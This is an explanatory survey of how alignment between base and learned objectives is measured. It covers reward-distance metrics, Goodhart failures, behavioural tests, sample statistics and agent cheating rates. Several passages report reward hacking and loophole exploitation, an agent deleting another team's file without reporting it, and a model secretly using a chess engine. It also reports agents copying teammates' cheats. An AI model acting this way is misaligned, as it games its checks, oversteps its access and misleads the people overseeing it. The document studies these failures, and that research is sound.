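*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization*, a 2022 forum post, argues that the base and learned objectives can't agree or disagree because the two functions have different domains. The base objective scores systems, while the learned objective scores one system's outputs. For example, training gives one score to a whole maze-solving network, while the network scores each plan it considers in a particular maze. The post concludes that robust alignment is an odd extreme case at best and perhaps impossible, but concedes that someone could avoid the problem by defining the comparison explicitly for a particular class of base objectives.

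Several commenters disagreed. One imagined a robot that tries to turn the world into paperclips and another that tries to turn it into staples. Each robot chooses among its own actions, so their preferences have different domains too, yet they conflict because both robots act on the same world. Another commenter asked in what sense a table of action values, trained to convergence on a problem with three states, had not learned its base objective. The table is a weaker example because it shows that a system can act perfectly by the base objective, but not that it contains an objective to compare.

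A third commenter constructed the comparison. Let x be a task, such as one maze, and let o be an output, such as a route through it. Suppose that training scores a system m by averaging over tasks:

$$f(m)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\big[u^*(x,m(x))\big]$$

Here ν is the distribution of training tasks, and u*(x, o) is the score for producing output o on task x. This rewrites the base objective as a function that scores outputs. The system, meanwhile, searches over internal candidates σ, such as encoded plans, and gives each one a score g_x(σ). Each candidate leads to some output φ(σ), so an output can inherit the score of the best candidate that leads to it:

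$$u_m(x,o)=\max_{\sigma:\,\varphi(\sigma)=o} g_x(\sigma)$$

Both u* and u_m now score pairs of tasks and outputs. In the red-door maze, u* is 1 for routes that end at a door, and u_m is 1 for routes that end at something red.

This answers the objection for ordinary training, which does score outputs on tasks. But a task that never occurs in training contributes nothing to f, so f is compatible with any value of u* on that task, as in the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The construction also assumes that the system has an internal score g_x.

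Another commenter suggested replacing only the system's goal and checking whether the system then scores higher on the base objective. If it does, the original goal was not fully aligned. As the commenter noticed, this test measures the goal together with the search used to pursue it, so a reasoning error like the three-fault robot's belief about soil could make a bad goal look good.

### Scatter plots and correlation

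Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent instead tried to maximize the output of a reward model, which learned from choices between short clips of play. To compare the two rewards, the researchers plotted the true reward, taken from the game's score, against the learned one, with a point for each stretch of 25 or 1,000 steps. If the learned reward is fully aligned, every point lies on a straight line.

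In the driving game Enduro, the points came close to this. In Q*bert, where the player colours tiles, a model trained on human choices aligned well over 1,000 steps. Over 25 steps, it missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. In Montezuma's Revenge, a model trained on human choices failed, partly because the person penalized deaths and the game's score does not.

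The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three games, the new agents found loopholes that raised the reward model's output dramatically while the true score collapsed. A scatter plot drawn from the earlier agent's play could not show these loopholes, because that agent had not visited the states where they occur. The reward model was also a separate network that the researchers could query at will, unlike an objective inside an agent.

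The usual way to turn such a plot into a number is the Pearson correlation:

$$\rho(X,Y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)\big]}{\sigma_X\sigma_Y}$$

Here μ is a mean and σ is a standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one. It doesn't depend on either objective's units or zero point, and it shouldn't, because these don't affect choices. But it does weight each point by how often it occurs in the sample.

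### An outcome missing from training

Suppose a cleaning robot can end its shift in one of four ways. Training rooms contain no plants, so the fourth outcome never occurs there.

| Outcome | Base value | Learned value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cleans the whole floor | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans most of the floor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Empties the plant pots into its bag and leaves soil everywhere | −1 | 2 |

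A tester computes the correlation between the two columns, giving the fourth outcome some weight and dividing the rest equally among the other three.

| Weight on the fourth outcome | Correlation | Regret when all four outcomes are available |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 2 |
| 25% | −0.50 | 2 |

The robot is the same in every row. Whenever it can reach the plants, it picks the fourth outcome and gets −1 when it could have had 1, so the regret is 2, the largest these values allow. The correlation goes from perfect to negative only because the tester changed the weights. Even a correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out this regret, because it describes a typical sampled outcome, while the robot picks the one outcome where the two columns disagree most.

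*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations that some base policy visits, such as ordinary human driving. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. In a simulation where a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic, average speed correlates with shorter total commuting time as long as the cars drive as people do. When the researchers trained a policy to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commuting times became longer than under the base policy. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model on human feedback.

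Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that if training penalizes a policy enough for visiting different situations from the base policy, maximizing the proxy will improve the true reward. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty has to be. So a correlation can limit harm, but only if the system stays close to the behaviour on which the correlation was measured.

### EPIC and the need for a standard form

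Comparing rewards gets harder when a system takes many actions in a row, because two reward functions with very different values can lead to the same behaviour. For example, multiplying every reward by a thousand changes no decision. Conversely, a reward function with tiny values and its negative are numerically close but lead to opposite behaviour. The numerical difference between two reward functions is therefore not a useful measure of the distance between them.

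Scaling is easy to remove. Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount rate, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. A robot then gets an extra 9 for entering the kitchen and −10 for leaving it. If it leaves one step after entering, the −10 is discounted to −9, and the extra rewards total 0. If it stays forever, it gets −1 at each later step, and these discounted rewards also add up to −9. The extra rewards always cancel, so they give no policy an advantage over another.

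Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, show that correlating the totals of whole episodes, as a scatter plot does, fails here. If episodes start in different states, shaping alone can drive the resulting distance towards either end of its range. Their own measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first puts each reward in a standard form:

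$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping attaches a bonus to the state s′, the first expectation subtracts it again, and the second does the same for s. The last removes any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards and converts it into a distance between 0 and 1:

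$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_B,R_L)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

R_B is the base objective and R_L is the learned one. The tester chooses a coverage distribution, which determines how much each transition counts in the correlation.

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret. Let J_B(π) be the expected total base reward of policy π, and let π_B and π_L be the best policies for the two rewards. Then

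$$J_B(\pi_B)-J_B(\pi_L)\;\leq\;\frac{16K\,\lVert R_B\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_B,R_L)$$

Here ‖R_B‖₂ measures the overall size of the base rewards. The important term is K, which must be large enough that K times the coverage of any transition is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given step. In the plant example, the robot picks the fourth outcome with certainty, so if that outcome has a coverage of 1%, K must be at least 100. If the coverage is 0%, no K is large enough and there is no guarantee. Even at 25%, the bound adapted to this single choice is correct but of no practical use, because it permits a loss of more than 40 when the largest possible loss is 2.

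The experiments are more encouraging, provided that coverage is broad. Gleave and colleagues had an agent navigate around a wall to a goal, and compared several rewards with the true one. For coverage, they used three sets of transitions, from an agent moving at random, an expert, and a mixture of both. They then trained new agents on each reward and measured their true return. Agents trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

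| Reward | EPIC distance, random | EPIC distance, expert | EPIC distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned by imitation, from states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the first three rewards, distance predicts performance well. The researchers designed the fourth, Mirage, to produce a misleadingly small distance. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random play seldom reaches that spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so on data from either one alone, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any other reward in the table. Only the mixture reveals the difference, because the expert's moves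 take the agent around the wall and the random moves then take it off the expert's path.

The training method that produced the imitation reward also produced a policy. That policy performed reasonably well, with a return of −5.4, even though the reward misled any agent trained on it from scratch.

A large EPIC distance doesn't prove that anything will go wrong. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret above zero in every environment. If each next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return, so regret is zero under any reward.

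### STARC and its two bounds

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, get such a floor by measuring distance relative to one particular environment. This lets them treat a further kind of difference as irrelevant. If a slippery floor sends a robot left or right with equal probability, paying it 2 for left and 0 for right is equivalent to paying 1 for both. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances, and one member uses this standard form:

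$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')-V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

V^π(s) is the total reward that a fixed policy π, such as acting at random, can expect from state s onwards. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a once than to follow π straight away. Averaging over next states removes the slippery-floor difference, and the V terms cancel any shaping. The distance comes from dividing each standardized reward by its size and subtracting:

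$$d(R_B,R_L)=\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert\frac{c(R_B)}{\lVert c(R_B)\rVert_2}-\frac{c(R_L)}{\lVert c(R_L)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

The factor of one half puts the result between 0 and 1. The result is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The upper bound covers any change of policy that the learned objective approves, not just a change to its favourite. If R_L ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

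$$J_B(\pi_1)-J_B(\pi_2)\;\leq\;U\,\Big(\max_{\pi}J_B(\pi)-\min_{\pi}J_B(\pi)\Big)\,d(R_B,R_L)$$

The bracket is the full range of base reward that policies can achieve in this environment. EPIC's bound instead uses the size of the rewards, which can be very large even where the agent's choices make little difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC satisfies no bound of the form above. The lower bound replaces U with a smaller constant, and for at least one pair of policies that R_L ranks this way, the loss is at least that constant times the range times the distance.

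Both constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 does not mean a loss of 10%. The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, which may not include the one the system would choose. Suppose a second robot assigns values of 1, −1, 0 and 0.8 to the four outcomes. When STARC is adapted to a single choice with all four outcomes possible, this robot's distance from the base objective is 0.81 and the original robot's is 0.87. The distances are nearly the same, but the original robot empties the pots, while the second cleans the whole floor and empties the pots only when it can't do that.

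The distance also has to be computed for the deployment environment. In the training environment, where rooms have no plants, the original robot's distance is 0 because STARC leaves out outcomes that cannot happen, so that result gives no information about deployment.

STARC predicted regret better than its predecessors. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small environments, its correlation with regret was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduced DARD to address a problem with EPIC, which evaluates learned rewards on transitions far from their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

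Estimates are less accurate in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues used a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2 and estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance is 0. They estimated 1.71 for an opposite reward and 1.38 for a random one, which is the correct order even though the values are inaccurate.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add two practical objections. EPIC needs samples of most transitions, but in a ten-by-ten grid, an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of the 10,000 or more transitions the formula covers. STARC needs the values V^π, and computing them can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which these measures were meant to avoid.

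### How a slight error can cause the worst behaviour

The harm in the plant example came from a large error about a single outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a slight error can be just as bad if it rewards a step towards a goal as though the step were itself a goal.

Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1, and the terminal goal gives a large reward M. In the first two states, the agent can move or stay. From the common state, a move succeeds only with a small probability ε. From the instrumental goal, a move always reaches the terminal goal, from which the agent returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving. The worst is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, for an average reward of −1.

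Suppose a proxy matches the true reward except that it assigns M/20 at the instrumental goal. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the averages per step are as follows.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep moving | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 5.00 | −1.00 |

An agent that maximizes the proxy stays, and so does as badly as possible. The reward at the terminal goal is twenty times as large, but the agent has to wait about a hundred steps in the common state for each visit, while it can collect the smaller reward at every step.

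Marklund and colleagues state the general result in terms of conflation. A proxy r̂ conflates reward with value to degree β if, apart from scale and a constant,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

Here r is the true reward, and V_* is the value of a state under the best policy, including all later rewards. They prove that for any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximizes a proxy with at least that much conflation earns an average true reward of −1. The instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal, so its value is nearly M, and even a small share of that value is a large reward. The proxy in the table corresponds to a β of only about 0.06.

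This proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.999 across the three equally weighted states. With uniform coverage, the EPIC distance is about 0.03. The STARC distance is about 0.98, with a discount rate close to 1 and a random policy for the standard form. STARC's standard form depends on whether moving or staying is better at the instrumental goal, and the two rewards rank moving and staying there in opposite order. EPIC doesn't account for how the environment works, so its distance doesn't reflect that the terminal reward is hard to revisit. EPIC's regret bound still holds only because it divides by 1 − γ, which makes the permitted loss enormous.

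The theorem covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure wherever the highest rewards are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. One of the loopholes in the Atari experiments fits this pattern. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key, which ends the level, but the agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose reward is learned from transcripts of good therapy. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a step towards a cure, but a cured patient leaves, so the therapist might keep getting the patient to resist for short periods without ever completing the cure.

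They trace the error to people judging a clip partly by what they expect to follow it, as in Marklund and Van Roy's treasure example. The standard learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the clips. With single-step clips and unlimited data, the method recovers the value function instead of the reward. The paper is about rewards that developers learn or write, but the mathematics applies to any system that maximizes r̂, including one whose learned objective values a useful step for its own sake. The latter case would be side-effect alignment in the 2019 classification.

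*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains such failures geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it visits each transition, and the possible policies together form a many-sided shape. A reward is a direction in the same space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward at first. Once the policy reaches the boundary of the shape, it has to move along that boundary to keep raising the proxy, and the true reward can then fall. How soon this happens depends on the shape as well as the angle. In the three-state example, the shape is very flat because no policy can visit the terminal goal often, so a slight change in the reward's direction moves the optimal policy to the opposite corner.

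A small distance therefore guarantees small harm only under conditions that the tester has to state and check. Either the comparison must cover whatever the system will seek out and use a measure that reflects what the deployment environment allows, or the system must stay close to the behaviour on which the tester compared the objectives. Measuring closeness in bits of information doesn't remove the need for such conditions, because the theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also assumes that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal in the environment is far worse than acting at random.

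### Inferring the learned objective first

All these measures take two reward functions as input. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes them as particularly suitable when data with true rewards are available, because developers can then evaluate a reward model without training a policy. In cases of pseudo-alignment, developers usually have the base objective but have to infer the learned one before they can compute any distance.

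Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone does not determine a reward unless the observer assumes something about how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask what happens if that assumption is only slightly wrong, and they measure the error in the inferred reward with STARC. Their results are mostly negative:

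- For standard models in which agents choose better actions more often, two rewards can be almost as far apart as STARC allows and still produce nearly identical policies. A tiny error in the observed behaviour can therefore lead to a huge error in the inferred reward.
- If the observer assumes the wrong discount rate, no guarantee better than an error of 0.5 is possible, however close the assumed rate is to the real one.
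- The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions lead to new states.
- A wrong assumption about how random the agent's choices are does no damage in the standard models.

The kitchen bonus shows why the discount rate matters so much. At a rate of 0.9, the bonus of 9 and the penalty of 10 cancel, so an observer who assumes 0.9 cannot tell whether they are part of the robot's reward. If the rate is really 0.89, a one-step visit earns 9 and loses 8.9, a negligible gain of 0.1. But nothing limits the size of the bonus. If the bonus and penalty were both a thousand times larger, they would still cancel at 0.9, but at 0.89 each visit would gain 100 and the robot should keep going in and out of the kitchen.

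These are worst cases. An observer who can rule out strange rewards in advance might do much better, so Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of candidates. It is hard to make sure that the restricted set still contains the true reward, especially for a learned objective, which we measure because it may not be what anyone expected.

Errors in inferring the learned objective carry over into the measured distance. EPIC and STARC both satisfy the triangle inequality, so the real distance between the base objective and the learned objective is at most the measured distance plus the inference error. If a tester measures 0.1 and the inference could be off by 0.5, the real distance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6.

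In the plant example, the robot's choices in training are consistent with any value for the fourth outcome. An observer who assumes −1 gets a distance of 0, while one who assumes 2 gets 0.87. To decide between them, a tester could look for the value inside the network or, without access to the robot's objective, put it in a room with a plant.

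## Estimating the degree of alignment from behaviour

A cleaning robot that leaves the floor dirty in a room with a plant may have a wrong goal or may just be bad at cleaning. So a tester has to ask whether a system's behaviour is directed at any goal before grading how well that behaviour matches the base objective.

### The agents-and-devices test

Langosco and colleagues turned this question into a calculation, using a method from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and actions in a run. Under the agent hypothesis, the system moves towards some goal, perhaps clumsily. Under the device hypothesis, it follows fixed rules that turn each observation into an action, with no goal involved. The tester doesn't know which goal or which rules, so the calculation averages over all the candidates:

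$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here R is a candidate goal, d is a candidate set of rules, and η is the weight each candidate gets before the tester sees the run. By this definition, a policy is pursuing the wrong goal if it earns little reward in the test and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average across its runs.

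Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where every accessible square was a candidate goal with equal weight. They modelled an agent as heading for its goal but sometimes making a random move, and averaged over every possible frequency of random moves. A device could sense only whether the cell in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. It had one preferred move for each kind of cell, but it also made random moves.

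The trajectories come from scripted policies rather than trained networks. The robust policy takes the shortest path to the goal wherever the goal is. The misgeneralizing policy takes the shortest path to the goal's old location. The incompetent policy has memorized one route, so from a new starting point it moves at random for 50 steps unless it happens to reach that route.

| Policy | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability that it is an agent |
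|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Incompetent | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation. The last column is p_agt divided by the sum of p_agt and p_dev, which treats the two hypotheses as equally likely beforehand. For the misgeneralizing policy, the agent hypothesis makes the trajectory about eight million times as probable as the device hypothesis does. For the incompetent policy, the device hypothesis does better, but only by a factor of about 14. Fifty random moves among four directions would score about 69, so the device hypothesis hardly explains this policy either.

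The robust and misgeneralizing policies correctly get the same probability, because both move towards a particular place, but they differ in reward. The same calculation can also rank the candidate goals by how well each predicts the path. For the misgeneralizing policy, the goal's old position should rank highest.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible weights for the candidate goals are hard to choose, and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger environments. The result also depends on which devices the tester allows. On this grid, a policy that moved right whenever the next cell was empty would probably count as a device, because one simple rule explains it and the agent hypothesis spreads its weight over hundreds of squares. That is awkward because the CoinRun agent seems to have learned to move right, and it got past enemies and obstacles to do so.

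Nobody can list the candidate goals of a language model in this way. The practical substitute is to check competence separately, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did by comparing an agent's returns on the proxy and the base objective.

### Tolerances for optimization and for harm

A competent system can still depart from the base objective a little or a lot, and a tester has to decide how much departure to accept. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, built two tolerances into a definition. They start with an alignment verifier, a function that labels a whole sequence of events as either acceptable or catastrophic. Let J_R(π) be the expected reward of policy π under objective R. Then R is (ε, δ)-aligned if, for every policy π,

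$$J_R(\pi)\geq\max_{\pi'}J_R(\pi')-\epsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad P_\pi(\text{acceptable})\geq 1-\delta$$

The definition requires every policy within ε of the best possible reward to lead to an acceptable sequence with probability at least 1 − δ. Raising δ makes the definition more lenient because it allows more catastrophes. Raising ε makes it stricter because more policies have to be safe.

One example is a fleet of self-driving cars whose reward covers accidents, speed and smoothness. The cars all stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the legal speed, without passengers to disturb them. This policy scores almost perfectly, so if the verifier always rejects that outcome, the reward is not (ε, δ)-aligned for any δ below 1.

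The definition measures the alignment of an objective, not of a system's current behaviour. The stuff-minimizing robot behaves acceptably because of its false belief, but its objective would still fail the definition because policies that actually minimize stuff are unacceptable. A tester who can't read the objective sees only the robot's current policy. They can estimate how often that policy causes a catastrophe, but not what a better optimizer with the same objective would do.

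Subtracting a huge penalty for every sequence the verifier rejects would align almost any reward, but people generally can't write such a verifier as a program. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also think the definition is too broad. If self-driving cars drive perfectly but put drivers out of work, and social unrest follows, the cars' objective fails the definition. They therefore narrow it to what happens inside a simulator, which excludes such remote effects but also any nearby harm the simulator doesn't model.

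### Requirements with thresholds

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace the single verifier with a large collection of narrow requirements. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how performance on sampled examples carries over to new ones. A requirement has three parts:

- a loss ℓ, which scores the system on one example, with lower scores being better;
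- a distribution D, from which the examples come;
- a threshold τ, the highest average loss that is still acceptable.

The paper calls this triple a "proxy", which has nothing to do with proxy alignment. If T is the whole population of requirements, the probability that a system h violates a randomly drawn one is

$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,D,\tau)\sim T}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(h,x)\big]>\tau\Big]$$

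The thresholds are there to stop good performance in one place from hiding bad performance in another. Suppose that hazards make up one in a thousand ordinary driving situations, and that two cars have these losses:

| Measure | Threshold | Car A | Car B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss in routine driving | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Collision rate in hazards | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Average loss over ordinary driving | none | 0.100 | 0.120 |

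Car A hits half of all hazards but still has the better average because hazards are rare. With thresholds, Car A violates one of the two requirements and Car B violates neither. Car A gets no credit for beating the 0.15 threshold by a wide margin, so its smooth routine driving can't make up for the collisions.

Thresholds don't prevent every kind of offsetting, though. The formula gives a share of requirements, so if T contained 99 equally weighted requirements about routine driving and one about hazards, Car A could fail the hazard requirement and still violate only 1% of the total. The people who choose the weights in T decide how much the collisions matter.

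### The misalignment gap and what it costs to estimate

A system may satisfy the requirements used in training and violate others. To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua let r_t(h) be the system's average loss on requirement t and square the amount by which it exceeds the threshold:

$$R(h;Q)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[r_t(h)-\tau_t\big]_+^2,\qquad G(h)=R(h;T)-R(h;T_{\text{train}})$$

The subscript + means anything below the threshold counts as zero. G is the misalignment gap, the average squared violation over all requirements minus the average over the training requirements. A pseudo-aligned system should have a large gap if T includes the situations where its objective differs from the base objective. A small gap is a good sign only if the system also does well on the training requirements, since a system that fails equally everywhere has a gap of zero.

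Their first theorem gives a number of tests that is enough to estimate G to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance that the estimate is too far off. The tester draws N fresh requirements from T and tries k new examples of each, then does the same with N draws from the training requirements:

$$N=\Big\lceil \tfrac{8}{\epsilon^{2}}\,\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}\Big\rceil \quad\text{and}\quad k=\lceil 1/\epsilon\rceil$$

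For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 8 × ln 80 / 0.01, which rounds up to 3,506 fresh requirements, and k is 10. The total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

These numbers split the permitted error evenly between two sources. Drawing only 3,506 requirements can put each of the two averages off by 0.025. Trying only 10 examples per requirement can add another 0.025, because a measured loss that lands above its threshold by chance counts as a violation, and losses that land below theirs don't offset it. Each average can therefore be off by 0.05, and the difference between them by 0.1.

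An error of 0.1 is large on this scale. A system that satisfies every training requirement but misses every fresh one by 0.3 has a gap of only 0.09, so its estimated gap could be zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a method that needs fewer examples because it assesses many requirements roughly and only a few carefully. The number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can do better in general. The number of fresh requirements still grows with 1/ε².

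A tester who only wants to rule out serious failures needs far fewer examples. Another of their theorems covers a test that a system passes only if its measured loss is within the threshold on every sampled requirement. With 60 requirements and 35 examples of each (2,100 in all), a system that misses more than a tenth of all requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good system may also fail, because 35 examples can make a requirement it barely satisfies look violated.

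All these guarantees assume that the tester can draw independently from a fixed population of requirements, that losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, and that the developers finished the system before the test. If the developers use the results to choose between versions, they need new requirements to grade the winner. The theorems don't assume that T reflects what people want, so they can't show that it does. Thousands of near-duplicate requirements might leave out something important. If T has no requirement about seafood, a model with the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found could pass, no matter how large N is.

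It is also unclear where 3,506 different requirements would come from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent write them, but point out that the agent might have the same blind spots as the system under test. Unlike the distances between reward functions, the gap can be estimated without first inferring the learned objective, so estimating it doesn't identify that objective.

### What zero failures can rule out

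Most testers report something simpler, a misalignment rate. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that by "safer than its predecessor" the company means that a model scored better on a particular set of tests. Even a model with no failures on the tests, the best possible score, could still have a positive misalignment rate.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in 800 independent samples is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.37%, so a tester who sees no failures can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At 0.37%, a system would give about 3,700 bad answers in a million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that ln(1/ν)/δ samples without a failure are enough to show, with confidence 1 − ν, that the rate is at most δ. Lowering the limit to 0.01% at 95% confidence would take about 30,000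 samples without a failure.

Their theorem assumes that a person can recognize every failure. They describe a chatbot that learns to make people happy by gradually making them less intelligent. Someone reading its conversations might find nothing wrong in any of them, and would then count zero failures.

The samples must also be independent, and often they are not. Suppose the 800 samples are 100 answers to each of eight questions. The 0.37% limit then holds for the average rate on those eight questions. For other questions of the same kind, the limit is likely to be higher, because answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, which makes the sample effectively smaller. In the extreme case, where a question triggers the failure either every time or never, the tester has only eight independent samples, and up to 31% of such questions could still trigger it. With a milder correlation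 of 0.1 between answers to the same question, a standard correction from survey statistics reduces the 800 answers to the equivalent of about 73, for a limit of roughly 4%. It is therefore better to ask 800 different questions once each.

### Cheating rates and what they leave open

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

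The differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing an agent for similar work, but several objectives could produce each rate. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed among them. A model that always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23 has a rate of 8.0%, and so does one that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario. The first model seems to have a context-dependent goal, or a goal it seldom has the opportunity to pursue, while the second could have a weak general tendency to cheat. A rate of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others.

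One of the cases Faisal describes is also ambiguous. An agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Perhaps it valued only free space. Or it may have failed to check who was using the file, which would be a failure of competence. A rate that counts both as cheating can't distinguish between them.

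Some apparent cheating comes from how a model interprets its instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra was supposed to show "your ability" at chess against a strong program. In all 20 attempts, Astra used a chess engine available on the computer and did not disclose this in its final output. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own thinking, and Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. Zero out of five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, but the difference from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance. A model whose objective was to win at any cost should have ignored the definition. A model whose objective was to win by permitted means would behave as Astra did, and so would one that follows instructions as it interprets them. Astra's failure to disclose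 the engine is harder to explain as a misreading.

The same model can also cheat at very different rates in different environments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit reduced the rate of exploits by 88%, without making the models worse at the tasks. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The paper attributes this to training that suppresses cheating only as long as an honest solution is within reach. A rate near zero on easy tasks may therefore show only that the model had no need to cheat.

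How often an agent cheats also depends on what other agents around it do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work in view, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. Any of these figures could be reported as "the" cheating rate, so a rate is of little use without a description of the situations in which it was measured.

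### Errors by automated judges

Testers usually have too many transcripts to read, so they get another language model to judge them. Suppose the judge catches a share s of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good outputs. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is

$$q=ps+(1-p)f$$

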